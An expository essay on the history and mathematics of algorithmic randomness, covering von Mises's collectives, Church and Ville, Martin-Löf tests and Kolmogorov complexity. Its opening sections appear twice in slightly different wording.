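# Algorithmic randomness, Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of universal machine

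## The problem of saying when a single sequence is random

Algorithmic randomness is the branch of mathematical logic that defines exactly what it means for a single sequence of 0s and 1s to be random. It grew out of a proposal that the applied mathematician Richard von Mises published in 1919, and it took its present form in the 1960s and 1970s, when mathematicians brought in the theory of computation. They developed three definitions. A sequence is random if it passes every effective statistical test (a Martin-Löf test), if it cannot be compressed into a shorter program, or if no effective betting strategy (a martingale) succeeds against it. All three definitions pick out the same sequences. The definition by compression uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which depends on the machine that runs the program. Several proposed definitions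 of an optimizer, an agent or a goal also rely on short programs, so they depend on the choice of machine too.

If we toss a fair coin a thousand times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, every particular sequence has probability 2^-1000. Yet most people would suspect the coin if they saw a thousand 1s, and hardly anyone would if they saw a sequence with no obvious pattern. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, trace the puzzle to the eighteenth century, when d'Alembert, Condorcet and Laplace debated whether letters that spell ROMA on a table could have landed that way by chance. Laplace answered that regular arrangements are few and irregular ones far more numerous. This explains the surprise only after someone has decided which arrangements count as regular, because every sequence belongs to some tiny class, even if that class contains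 only the sequence itself.

Modern probability theory uses the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov gave in 1933. They assign probabilities to sets of outcomes but, as Terwijn (2015) points out in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness*, do not define what an individual random object is. Knowing how an outcome was produced doesn't settle the question either, because a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, and the result then has an obvious pattern even though chance produced it. The kind of randomness at issue here is a property of the result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* calls it "product randomness".

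### Strings, sequences and machines

A string is a finite row of 0s and 1s, such as 0110, and a sequence is an infinite one, such as 010101…. The sharpest definitions of randomness apply to sequences, because there is no clean boundary between random and nonrandom strings. If we start with a string of a thousand 1s and change it one digit at a time into a typical result of a thousand coin tosses, no single change makes it random. Von Mises thought of infinite sequences as an idealization, like the endless lines of geometry.

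The uniform measure of a set of sequences is the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses lands in it. The sequences that begin with 101 have measure 1/8, and those that begin with any given string of length n have measure 2^-n. A null set is a set of measure zero, which means that regions of this kind can cover it with a total measure as small as one likes. For example, the set of sequences with a 0 in every even place is null. Only 2^n different strings can make up the first 2n terms of such a sequence, and the region for each string has measure 2^-2n. Together these regions cover the set, and their measures add up to 2^-n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows.

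A sequence is computable if a program that always halts can give any of its terms, and a set is computable if such a program can decide whether any given item belongs to it. The alternating sequence is computable, and so are the binary digits of π. A set is computably enumerable (c.e.) if a program can list its members one by one, perhaps without ever finishing. The programs that eventually halt form such a set, since one program can run all the others side by side and print the name of each as it halts. The set is not computable, because Alan Turing proved that no program can tell in every case whether another will halt. A real-valued function is c.e. if a program can approximate its values from below. For example, the function that equals 1 for programs that halt and 0 for the rest is c.e., because a program can start with the guess 0 and raise it to 1 if the program in question halts.

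A universal machine is a program that can run any other program given its code, much as a Python interpreter runs any Python script. Many universal machines exist, at least one for every general-purpose programming language.

### Why "belongs to no null set" fails

In 1909 the French mathematician Émile Borel proved that the sequences whose frequency of 1s does not settle at 1/2 form a null set. A sequence with two 1s for every 0 therefore belongs to a null set, and that seems a good reason not to call it random. Sequences that violate other statistical laws also form null sets, so one might call a sequence random if it belongs to no null set.

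No sequence meets this definition, so it excludes typical sequences along with the alternating one. For any sequence X and every n, the set of sequences that share X's first n terms contains X and has measure 2^-n, so the set {X} is null. In terms of properties, fair tosses differ from X somewhere with probability one, and X lacks this property.

The Dutch topologist Hans Freudenthal assumed that any formal definition of disorder would end in contradiction. Terwijn treats this as a misconception. A definition can avoid the contradiction by specifying in advance a limited collection of null sets that a random sequence must avoid. Any countable collection will do. For any ε > 0, we can cover the first null set with regions of total measure at most ε/2, the second with regions of total measure at most ε/4, and so on. Together these regions cover every set in the collection and have total measure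 at most ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the union of the null sets is itself null, and almost every sequence avoids all of them. (The argument does not apply to the collection of all one-member sets, which is uncountable.) Randomness is then relative to the chosen collection, so a definition is only as good as the reason for choosing that collection over another.

### Von Mises's collectives

Von Mises met a version of this problem when he set out to define probability as a limiting frequency, because he had to say which sequences have frequencies that count as probabilities. He called these sequences collectives. For coin tosses, he required that the frequency of 1s converge to some number p, and that it converge to the same p in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. A selection rule decides whether to include each term by looking only at the terms before it. For example,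 a rule could include the terms in prime-numbered places, or each term that comes right after a 1.

The second condition rules out 101010…, where 1s have frequency 1/2 overall but frequency 1 among the odd-numbered terms. Von Mises took the condition from gambling. He observed that gamblers at Monte Carlo had tried countless systems for choosing when to bet, and none had improved their chances in the long run.

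Von Mises did not specify which rules were admissible. Between 1928 and 1935, Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each proposed, in effect, admitting only rules that select a term when the few terms just before it match a fixed string. The sequences that count as random under these rules when p is 1/2 are called normal, and every string of length n occurs in them with frequency 2^-n. But some normal sequences are wholly predictable. Writing the binary numerals 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on end to end, as David Champernowne did with decimal numerals in 1933, gives a normal sequence whose millionth term anyone can work out. Von Mises would not accept such sequences as random.

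Admitting every rule also fails, because then no collectives exist except in the trivial cases where p is 0 or 1. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises’ Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, recounts this objection by the German mathematician Erich Kamke. In any sequence where 1s and 0s both keep occurring, the places of the 1s form a set of numbers. "Include exactly these places" is, mathematically, a rule that depends only on the place and never on the term, yet it selects nothing but 1s. Michiel van Lambalgen has defended von Mises by noting that he did not think of a collective as a finished object whose 1s are available for inspection. That is a fair reading of von Mises, but it requires a departure from ordinary mathematics and still leaves him without a proof that collectives exist.

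Abraham Wald supplied the proof. In February 1935 he heard Popper speak on collectives at Karl Menger's mathematical seminar in Vienna, and he responded by proposing that the rules someone can use are those that some system of logic can express. Such a system has countably many symbols, so it has countably many formulas and can express only countably many rules. For any countable list of rules and any p strictly between 0 and 1, collectives are abundant. A short proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proofs of Selected Theorems* uses a 1936 result of Joseph Doob's, that the terms a selection rule picks from fair tosses also behave like fair tosses. Each rule therefore fails only on a null set, and a countable union of null sets is null.

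Wald also showed how to build a collective from the rules. Suppose the list contains just one, "include each term that comes right after a 1". Sort the places into those that the rule includes and those that it skips, and within each group write 1, 0, 1, 0 in turn:

- Place 1 has nothing before it. The rule skips it, and as the first skipped place it gets a 1.
- Place 2 follows a 1. The rule includes it, and as the first included place it gets a 1.
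- Place 3 follows a 1 as well, and the included group is now due a 0.
- Place 4 follows a 0, and the skipped group is due a 0.

Continuing this way produces 110011001100…, with frequency 1/2 both overall and among the included terms. This sequence is no less predictable than the alternating one, so a sequence can satisfy a short list of rules and still be easy to predict. With n rules, the places fall into up to 2^n groups, according to which rules include them. For an infinite list, Wald introduced the rules one at a time, far enough apart that the transitions do not affect the limiting frequency.

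That left the question of which list to use. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940), the logician Alonzo Church objected that Wald's criterion was "unavoidably relative" to the choice of logical system and therefore somewhat artificial. He proposed admitting exactly the computable rules instead. He argued that a roulette player cannot use a system, even an explicitly defined one, without a way to calculate when to bet. The choice also looked less arbitrary than a choice of logic, because Church's definition of computability had proved equivalent to Turing's.

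Only countably many programs exist, so by Wald's theorem almost every sequence is random in Church's sense. But no computable sequence is, because if a program can calculate the terms, another can use that program to select only the places that hold a 1. Any proof that Church-random sequences exist therefore has to be indirect. Church conceded that this made simple questions about coin tossing depend on methods of analysis he called dubious, but he thought any weaker definition would fall short of what von Mises had intended.

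### Ville's sequence

By then the French mathematician Jean Ville had shown that no countable list of selection rules is enough to define randomness. He had attended Menger's seminar as a student, announced his result in a short note in 1936, and published the proof in a thesis and book in 1939. For any such list, there is a sequence in which the frequency of 1s tends to 1/2, both overall and in every infinite subsequence that the rules select, but the 0s never outnumber the 1s. In fair coin tosses, by contrast, the running frequency of 1s goes above 1/2 infinitely often and below it infinitely often, with probability one. Ville's sequence therefore belongs to an ordinary null set that the selection rules cannot exclude.

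Bienvenu and colleagues observe that Wald's own construction already has the defect that the running frequency of 1s never drops below a half. The construction interleaves copies of 101010…, and each copy has at least as many 1s as 0s at every stage, so the whole sequence does too. For example, interleaving two copies gives 110011001100…, where the running frequency of 1s is 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 2/3, 4/7, 1/2, and so on.

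A cleverer rule will not always catch such a sequence. Let the lead be the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. In 110011001100… the lead keeps returning to zero and the next term is then always a 1, so the computable rule "include the next term whenever the lead is zero" selects only 1s. If the lead of a Ville sequence for Church's full list of rules kept returning to some lowest level, a similar computable rule would select an endless run of 1s, and the sequence would fail Church's condition. The lead must therefore grow without bound, but slowly, because the frequency still tends to 1/2. A gambler who stakes one coin on 1 at every toss never drops below the starting capital and eventually wins any sum, although the average winnings per toss, which are all that frequencies measure, shrink to zero. Zaffora Blando gives the gambler's argument in general form. Ville proposed judging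 a sequence by the gambler's capital instead, which is the idea behind martingales.

Ville's ideas met a cool reception. When Maurice Fréchet presented them at a colloquium in Geneva in 1937, Wald protested that critics who had blamed von Mises's theory for excluding some sequences now blamed it for not excluding enough. Von Mises accepted the theorem and saw no reason to change his theory. Van Lambalgen has since argued that von Mises was right, because he needed only enough irregularity to recover the ordinary rules of probability from frequencies, and collectives provide that. I think this defence holds for von Mises's theory of probability. It is much weaker for his account of randomness, because he had justified the second condition by the impossibility of a successful gambling system, and Ville's sequence allows one.

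## The problem of saying when a single sequence is random

Algorithmic randomness is the branch of mathematical logic that defines exactly what it means for a single sequence of 0s and 1s to be random. It grew out of a proposal that the applied mathematician Richard von Mises published in 1919, and it took its present form in the 1960s and 1970s, when mathematicians brought in the theory of computation. They arrived at three definitions, which turned out to pick out the same sequences. A sequence is random under the first if it passes every effective statistical test (a Martin-Löf test), under the second if it cannot be compressed into a shorter program, and under the third if no effective betting strategy (a martingale) succeeds against it. The second definition rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which depends on the machine that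 runs the program. Several proposed definitions of an optimizer, an agent or a goal also rely on short programs, so they depend on the choice of machine too.

If you toss a fair coin a thousand times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a sequence of a thousand 1s has probability 2^-1000, as does every other particular sequence. Yet a thousand 1s would make most people suspect the coin, while hardly anyone would suspect it after seeing a patternless sequence. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, trace the puzzle to the eighteenth century, when d'Alembert, Condorcet and Laplace debated whether letters that spell ROMA on a table could have landed that way by chance. Laplace answered that regular arrangements are few and irregular ones vastly more numerous. That explains the surprise only after someone has decided which arrangements count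 as regular, because every sequence belongs to some tiny class, if only the class containing that sequence alone.

The axioms of modern probability theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, assign probabilities to sets of outcomes. As Terwijn (2015) points out in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness*, they do not define what it means for an individual object to be random. Knowing how an outcome was produced does not settle the question either, because a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, and the result then has an obvious pattern even though the process was as chancy as ever. The randomness at issue here is that of the result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* calls "product randomness".

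### Strings, sequences and machines

A string is a finite row of 0s and 1s, such as 0110. A sequence is an infinite one, such as 010101… The sharpest definitions of randomness apply to sequences, because no clear boundary separates random strings from the rest. If we change a string of a thousand 1s, one bit at a time, into a typical result of coin tossing, no single change makes it random. Von Mises thought of infinite sequences as an idealization, like the endless lines of geometry.

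The uniform measure of a set of sequences is the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses lands in it. The sequences that begin with 101 have measure 1/8, and those that begin with a particular string of length n have measure 2^-n. A null set is a set of measure zero, which means that one can cover it with sets of this kind whose measures add up to as little as one likes. For example, the sequences with a 0 in every even place form a null set. Only 2^n different strings can make up the first 2n terms of such a sequence, and the set of all sequences that begin with any one of those strings has measure 2^-2n. The measures of these covering sets add up to 2^-n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows.

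Something is computable if a program that always halts gives the answer. The alternating sequence is computable, and so are the binary digits of π. A set is computably enumerable (c.e.) if a program can list its members one by one, perhaps without ever finishing. The programs that eventually halt form such a set, since one program can run all the others side by side and list each one as it halts. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell in every case whether another will halt, so this set is not computable. A real-valued function is c.e. if a program can approximate its values from below. One example is the function that equals 1 for programs that halt and 0 for the rest, since the approximation can start at 0 and rise to 1 if the program halts.

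A universal machine is a program that can run any other program given that program's code, as a Python interpreter runs any Python script. There are many universal machines, at least one for every general-purpose programming language.

### Why "belongs to no null set" fails

An obvious definition would call a sequence random if it belongs to no null set. In 1909 the French mathematician Émile Borel proved that the sequences whose frequency of 1s does not settle at 1/2 form a null set. A sequence with two 1s for every 0 belongs to this set, which seems a good reason not to call it random. Other statistical laws rule out the sequences in other null sets.

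No sequence meets this definition. For any sequence X and every n, the set of sequences that share X's first n terms contains X and has measure 2^-n, so the set whose only member is X is null. Fair tosses therefore have the property "differs from X somewhere" with probability one, but X lacks it.

The Dutch topologist Hans Freudenthal assumed that any formal definition of disorder would end in contradiction. Terwijn treats this as a misconception. The contradiction can be avoided by fixing in advance a limited collection of null sets and requiring a random sequence to lie outside all of them. If the collection is countable, almost every sequence meets this requirement. To see why, take any ε > 0 and cover the first null set with regions of total measure at most ε/2, the second with regions of total measure at most ε/4, and so on. Together these regions have total measure at most ε, so the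 union of the null sets is itself null. The argument does not apply to the collection of all one-member sets, which is uncountable. Randomness defined this way is relative to the chosen collection, so a definition is only as good as the reason for choosing that collection over another.

### Von Mises's collectives

Von Mises encountered a version of this problem because he wanted to define probability as a limiting frequency, and he needed to say in which sequences a frequency counts as a probability. He called these sequences collectives. For coin tosses, he required that the frequency of 1s converge to some number p, and that it converge to the same p in any infinite subsequence picked out by a selection rule. A selection rule decides whether to include each term by looking only at the terms before it. For example, a rule might include the terms in prime-numbered places, or each term that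 comes right after a 1.

The second condition rules out 101010…, where 1s have frequency 1/2 overall but frequency 1 among every other term starting with the first. Von Mises based the condition on the experience of gamblers at Monte Carlo. He observed that they had tried countless systems for choosing when to bet, and that none had improved their chances in the long run.

Von Mises did not specify which rules for selecting terms were admissible. Between 1928 and 1935, Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each proposed, in effect, admitting only rules that select a term when the few terms just before it match a fixed string. When the limiting frequency p of 1s is 1/2, the sequences whose frequency no such rule changes are the normal ones, in which every string of length n appears with frequency 2^-n. But some normal sequences are completely predictable. Writing the binary numerals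 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on end to end, as David Champernowne did with decimal numerals in 1933, gives a normal sequence whose terms can all be computed. Von Mises would not accept such sequences as random.

Allowing every rule fails too. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises’ Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, recounts an objection by the German mathematician Erich Kamke. In any sequence where 1s and 0s both keep occurring, the places of the 1s form a set of numbers, and "include exactly these places" is, mathematically, a rule that depends only on a term's place and not on its value. This rule selects only 1s, so no collectives exist except in the trivial cases where p is 0 or 1. Michiel van Lambalgen has defended von Mises's approach by noting that von Mises did not think of a collective as a finished object whose 1s can be inspected. That is a fair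 reading, but it requires departing from ordinary mathematics and still provides no proof that collectives exist.

Abraham Wald proved that for any countable list of selection rules, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, there are many collectives. In February 1935, after hearing Popper speak on collectives at Karl Menger's mathematical seminar in Vienna, he argued that a rule someone can use must be expressible in some system of logic. Such a system has countably many symbols and therefore countably many formulas, so it can express only countably many rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proofs of Selected Theorems* gives a short proof of Wald's result. It uses Joseph Doob's 1936 theorem that the terms a selection rule picks from fair tosses also behave like fair tosses. Each rule therefore fails only on a null set, and the union of countably many null sets is null.

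Wald also showed how to build a collective from the rules. Suppose the list contains just one, "include each term that comes right after a 1". Sort the places into those that the rule includes and those that it skips, and within each group write 1, 0, 1, 0 in turn:

- Place 1 has nothing before it. The rule skips it, and as the first skipped place it gets a 1.
- Place 2 follows a 1. The rule includes it, and as the first included place it gets a 1.
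- Place 3 follows a 1 as well, and the included group is now due a 0.
- Place 4 follows a 0, and the skipped group is due a 0.

Alternating 1 and 0 separately among the places the rule includes and the places it leaves out gives 110011001100…, with frequency 1/2 both overall and among the included terms. This sequence is as predictable as the alternating one, which shows how little a short list of rules demands. With n rules, the places fall into as many as 2^n groups, one for each combination of rules that include them, and 1 and 0 alternate within each group. For an infinite list, Wald introduced the rules one at a time, far enough apart that the transitions do not affect the limiting frequency.

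That left open which list of rules to use. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church objected, in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, that Wald's criterion was "unavoidably relative" to the choice of logical system and therefore somewhat artificial. He proposed admitting exactly the computable rules. He argued that a roulette player cannot use a system that merely exists as a mathematical function, or even one with an explicit definition, without a way to calculate when to bet. Computability also looked like a less arbitrary choice than a particular logic, since Church's own definition of it had proved equivalent to Turing's.

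Only countably many programs exist, so Wald's theorem applies and almost every sequence is random in Church's sense. But no computable sequence is, because a program that selects places can calculate the terms and include only the places that hold a 1. Any proof that Church-random sequences exist therefore has to be indirect. Church conceded that this made simple questions about coin tossing depend on methods of analysis he called dubious, but he thought any weaker definition would fall short of what von Mises had intended.

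### Ville's sequence

By then the French mathematician Jean Ville, who had attended Menger's seminar as a student, had already shown that no countable list of selection rules is enough to define randomness. He announced the result in a short note of 1936 and published the proof in a thesis and book of 1939. For any such list, there is a sequence in which the frequency of 1s tends to 1/2, both overall and in every infinite subsequence that the rules select, yet the 0s never outnumber the 1s. In fair coin tosses, the running frequency goes both above and below 1/2 infinitely often with probability one. Ville's sequence therefore belongs to an ordinary null set that selection rules cannot exclude.

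Bienvenu and colleagues observe that Wald's own construction already has the defect. It interleaves copies of 101010…, and each copy has at least as many 1s as 0s at every stage, so the whole sequence does too. For example, interleaving two copies gives 110011001100…, in which the running frequency of 1s is 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 2/3, 4/7, 1/2, and so on, never dropping below 1/2.

A computable rule can catch some sequences in which the 1s never fall behind the 0s. Let the lead be the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. In 110011001100… the lead keeps returning to zero, and the next term is then always a 1, so the rule "include the next term whenever the lead is zero" selects only 1s. If the lead of a Ville sequence for Church's full list of rules kept returning to some lowest level, a similar computable rule would select an endless run of 1s, and the sequence would fail Church's condition.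 Its lead must therefore grow without bound, but slowly, because the frequency of 1s still tends to 1/2. A gambler who stakes one coin on 1 at every toss never drops below the starting capital and eventually wins any given sum, but the limiting frequency doesn't reveal this because the average winnings per toss tend to zero. Zaffora Blando gives the gambler's argument in general form. Ville's own remedy was to judge a sequence by the gambler's capital, which is the idea behind martingales.

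Ville's ideas got a cool reception when Maurice Fréchet presented them at a colloquium in Geneva in 1937. Wald protested that critics who had blamed the theory for excluding some sequences now blamed it for not excluding enough. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his theory. Van Lambalgen has since argued that collectives serve von Mises's purpose, because he needed only enough irregularity to recover the ordinary rules of probability from frequencies. This is a reasonable defence of his theory of probability but a much weaker one of his account of randomness, since he had justified the second condition by the impossibility of a successful gambling system, and Ville's sequence allows one.

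Part of this quarrel was over what a definition of randomness has to do, a kind of task the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described in 1950. He called it explication, the replacement of an inexact concept (the explicandum) by an exact one (the explicatum). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* discusses his four requirements: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness (roughly, how many general laws or theorems the new concept lets one state) and simplicity, which ranks below the others. All four are matters of degree, and an explication may depart from the old concept. In an example of Carnap's from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, biologists did well to stop counting whales as fish, although the everyday word had covered them. Carnap held that because the explicandum is vague, nobody can call an explication simply correct or incorrect. His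 model case was a definition of dimension by Menger, who hosted the seminar where Wald and Ville had taken up collectives. By these criteria, Church's definition is clearly more exact than von Mises's, but Ville's sequence counts against its similarity to the ordinary notion of randomness.

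## Three accounts of randomness: typical, incompressible, unpredictable

After the Geneva colloquium most probabilists worked directly from Kolmogorov's axioms, and by the 1950s few mathematicians were interested in collectives. Bienvenu and colleagues date the revival to the 1960s, when researchers began to apply the theory of computation to statistical tests, descriptions and betting strategies as well as to selection rules. Between 1965 and 1975 this work produced the definitions of randomness by tests, compression and betting.

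### Typicality: passing every effective test

To test whether a coin is fair, a statistician chooses, before seeing any tosses, a small set of outcomes that would count against fairness, called the critical region. The probability that a fair coin produces one of these outcomes is the significance level of the test. The mathematician Per Martin-Löf based a definition of randomness on this practice in *The Definition of Random Sequences* (1966).

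Take a test for too many 1s on strings of length 10. There are 1,024 such strings, so at level 2^-m the critical region may contain at most 2^(10-m) of them. We fill it with the strings that have the most 1s, stopping before the limit would be broken:

| Level | Strings allowed in the region | A string fails if it has | Strings that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-1 | 512 | at least six 1s | 386 |
| 2^-2 | 256 | at least seven 1s | 176 |
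| 2^-3 | 128 | at least eight 1s | 56 |
| 2^-5 | 32 | at least nine 1s | 11 |
| 2^-7 | 8 | ten 1s | 1 |

The string 1111011101 has eight 1s. It fails at level 2^-4, where the region may hold up to 64 strings, and passes at level 2^-5. Martin-Löf's own version counts a shortage of 1s as well as an excess. For long strings, the allowed deviation grows in proportion to the square root of the length. A string of a million tosses fails at level 2^-10 if its number of 1s is more than about 1,650 away from 500,000.

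In general, a test for strings consists of critical regions U_1, U_2, U_3 and so on, each inside the one before. For every n, U_m contains at most 2^(n-m) of the strings of length n. A single program lists the members of all the regions, which makes the test effective. Nobody can apply a test without an explicit prescription for its critical regions, and Martin-Löf made "explicit prescription" exact by relying on Church's thesis, which identifies explicit procedures with programs. He described being listed by a program as the weakest requirement we can imagine, and noted that the tests statisticians use are all much simpler than this requirement allows.

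A sequence fails at a given level if one of its initial segments (its first n terms, for some n) fails there. Franklin and Porter's *Key Developments in Algorithmic Randomness* (2019) gives the modern form of the resulting definition. A Martin-Löf test is a series of regions U_1, U_2, U_3, …, where U_i has measure at most 2^-i. A single program produces a list of strings for each i, and U_i consists of all sequences that begin with a string on the i-th list. A sequence fails the test if it lies in every U_i, and it is Martin-Löf random if it passes every Martin-Löf test.

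Sequences with a 0 in every even place fail a simple test in which U_i, the set of all sequences whose first 2i terms fit this pattern, has measure 2^-i.

A test can also catch sequences with too many 1s. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent trials, 1s make up at least 60% of the first n tosses with probability at most e^(-0.02n). Let U_i be the set of sequences in which this happens for some n ≥ 200 + 35i. The bounds for all those n add up to less than 2^-i, and a program can list the strings that meet this condition by checking all strings in order of length. A sequence whose share of 1s settles at two-thirds lies in every U_i, so it fails the test. Similar tests, with larger numbers in place of 200 and 35, catch sequences whose share settles at 51% or 50.1%.

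Martin-Löf argued that the definition includes everything a statistician or probabilist could want. In n tosses, a fair coin should produce about n/2 1s, about n/4 runs of 0s and about n/16 occurrences of 0110, and the list of such requirements is endless. He wanted to deal with them all at once. He argued that any test "of present or future use in statistics" comes with an explicit prescription for its critical regions. Similarly, a proof that a law of probability holds with probability one constructs coverings of the exceptions with arbitrarily small measure, and such a construction is in effect a test.

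Martin-Löf's definition excludes Ville's sequence, which Church's definition admits. Franklin and Porter note that every Martin-Löf random sequence obeys the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the running frequency of 1s strays from 1/2 as it converges. This law implies that the frequency goes above and below 1/2 infinitely often, which does not happen in Ville's sequence. Every Martin-Löf random sequence also satisfies Church's condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* explains why: applying a computable selection rule and then a significance test amounts to a single, more complicated significance test.

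### One test that does the work of all

The definition refers to infinitely many tests, but Martin-Löf showed that one of them is enough. His proof begins by listing all tests. A program can go through all programs that list strings, but no program can determine in advance which of them respect the size limits. So the program runs each one and accepts its strings one at a time, stopping before any string that would make a region too large. Every listing then yields a valid test, and those that already respected the limits are unchanged.

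Martin-Löf combined the tests on the list by shifting the i-th test by i levels. Without the shift, the first regions of these infinitely many tests, each of measure up to 1/2, could together cover everything. Region U_m of the combined test consists of region m+1 of test 1, region m+2 of test 2, and so on. These pieces have measures of at most 2^-(m+1), 2^-(m+2), …, which add up to 2^-m, so the combination is itself a Martin-Löf test.

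A sequence that fails test 7 lies in all of that test's regions. It therefore lies in region m+7 for every m, and so in every U_m, which means it also fails the combined test. For strings, combining the tests loses a fixed amount of strictness for each test. A string that fails test 7 at level 2^-20 is certain to fail the combined test at level 2^-13, but not necessarily at stricter levels. Martin-Löf called a test with this property universal.

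The sequences that fail a universal test form the largest null set that a program can cover in this way. This set is the union of all such null sets, and because it is null, almost every sequence is Martin-Löf random. Requiring a random sequence to belong to no null set at all would leave no random sequences, because the union of all null sets contains every sequence. Listing the tests in another order would give a different universal test, which might assign different levels to particular strings, but the random sequences would be the same.

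If a sequence fails at level m, meaning that it lies in U_m, someone who reads it term by term while the program lists strings will eventually find one of its initial segments on the list. No finite amount of reading can confirm that a sequence passes, because the program may still list one of its initial segments later.

### Incompressibility: having no short program

Kolmogorov came to randomness from a question about information. Claude Shannon's information theory assigns an amount of information to a message according to its probability, which suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams. In a 1965 paper, published in English as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968), Kolmogorov asked how much information *War and Peace* contains. Answering in Shannon's terms would require a set of "possible novels" and a probability for each, which are hard to specify.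 Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an individual object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Let M be a machine that takes a string as its program and either prints a string or never halts. C_M(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes M print x. The plain complexity C(x) is C_M(x) for a fixed universal machine M. Choosing another universal machine changes the values by at most a constant. Kolmogorov stressed that the values are meaningful only when they are large enough to make the constant negligible.

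Franklin and Porter compare two strings of length 50,000. One consists entirely of 1s, so a short program can print it by repeating "1" 50,000 times. The other comes from tossing a coin and very probably has no regularity that would let a program much shorter than the string print it. No string needs a program much longer than itself, because a program can contain the string and print it. For a string x of length n, the length C(x) of the shortest program that prints x is therefore at most n plus a constant, and x is called random if C(x) is close to this maximum.

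Most strings cannot be shortened by much. A string of length n that can be shortened by more than c bits has a program of length at most n-c-1. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n-c-1) = 2^(n-c) - 1 strings that short. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n-c) of the 2^n strings of length n can be shortened by more than c bits. With c = 10, this is fewer than one string in a thousand, whatever the length.

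This account has the advantage of mentioning no particular regularity. Any pattern that a program can exploit shortens the string's description, whether or not anyone has thought of a test for it. In a 1963 article, as Bienvenu and colleagues relate, Kolmogorov still followed von Mises. He counted a long string as random if the simplest selection rules, of which there can be only a few, barely changed its frequencies. His 1965 paper replaced that condition with complexity, though it mentions randomness only in a closing remark. There he considers any large set with a short description and treats as "random" the members whose complexity is close to the logarithm of the set's size. A string of length 1,000 with a 0 in every even place has a program of about 500 bits, so it is far from random among all strings of that length, but it may well be a random member of the set of strings with that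 pattern.

Two other people independently had similar ideas. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher interested in prediction, used program length to decide how much weight to give each possible explanation of the data. He explained the idea in technical reports in 1960 and 1962 and published it in 1964. Gregory Chaitin suggested, in an essay he wrote when he entered high school in New York in 1962, that a string is random if no program shorter than the string can produce it.

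Kolmogorov pointed out a drawback of the definition, that C is not computable. No general method determines whether a program will ever print anything, so we can never rule out that some short program, still running, will eventually print x. We can only lower our estimate of C(x) when we find a shorter program that prints x.

### Why plain complexity fails for sequences

Martin-Löf discovered that no sequence has a constant c such that C(x) ≥ n - c for every initial segment x of length n, so this seemingly natural way of extending the definition to sequences fails. As Franklin and Porter state the result, every sequence has infinitely many initial segments of length n whose complexity is at most n - log n, where log is to base 2.

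A program carries information in its length as well as in its bits. Suppose a sequence begins with 101. Putting a 1 in front gives 1101, which is 13 in binary. Let the next 13 terms of the sequence be a program. We can build a machine that counts the bits of its program, writes the count in binary, drops the leading 1, and prints what is left, followed by the program. Given these 13 bits, it prints 101 and then the 13 bits. These are the first 16 terms of the sequence, so the program is three bits shorter than its output.

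The trick works for any m. The first m terms, with a 1 in front, form the binary numeral for some number k between 2^m and 2^(m+1). A program made of the next k terms then yields the first m + k terms, which saves m bits, or about log k. With m = 20, the program saves 20 bits on an initial segment of between one and two million terms. A universal machine needs a fixed number of extra bits to simulate the special machine, but the saving exceeds that number once m is large enough.

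This argument applies to every sequence, including one produced by coin tossing. Most strings of a given length are still incompressible, but as a sequence grows, its length repeatedly reaches values that encode the sequence's beginning.

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, found that the flaw also affects finite cases. In a letter to Kolmogorov written between August 1970 and January 1971, which Bienvenu and colleagues reproduce, he considered choosing a length at random from 2^100 possibilities and then a string of that length by fair tosses. Each string of length n has probability 2^-(n+100), so it ought to take about n+100 bits to specify, but its plain complexity is at most n plus a constant. Every outcome looks about 100 bits short of random because plain complexity leaves out the information in the length.

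### Programs that mark their own end

The machine in the last example could count the bits of its program only because something outside the program marked where it ended. The remedy was to require every program to contain this information, so that it counts toward the program's length. On a prefix-free machine, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can read bits one at a time and determine from them alone when the program is complete.

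Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (2004), describe how many extra bits it takes to mark an end in this way. The crudest method is to write a 0 in front of every bit and finish with a 1. The reader checks every other bit and stops at the first 1. This doubles the length of the string. It takes fewer bits to encode only the length this way and then copy the string unchanged. For a string of 1,000 bits, the length takes 10 bits to write and 20 after doubling, and the final 1 brings the total to 1,021. In general, a string of length n needs about 2 log n extra bits.

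Some extra length of this kind is unavoidable, as we can see by feeding a prefix-free machine the results of coin tosses. The machine reads a given program of length k with probability 2^-k, and it can't read two different programs in one run because neither is the beginning of the other. The probabilities 2^-k for all valid programs therefore add up to at most 1. Short programs take up more of this total than long ones, which limits how many programs can be short.

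The special machine in the example is not bound by this limit. For every k, it accepts all 2^k strings of length k as programs, and the strings of any one length would use up the allowed total on their own. A prefix-free machine that accepted strings of every length would have to divide that total among the lengths. The shares cannot all be as large as 1/k, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. So for infinitely many k, programs must be longer by more than the log k bits the trick had saved.

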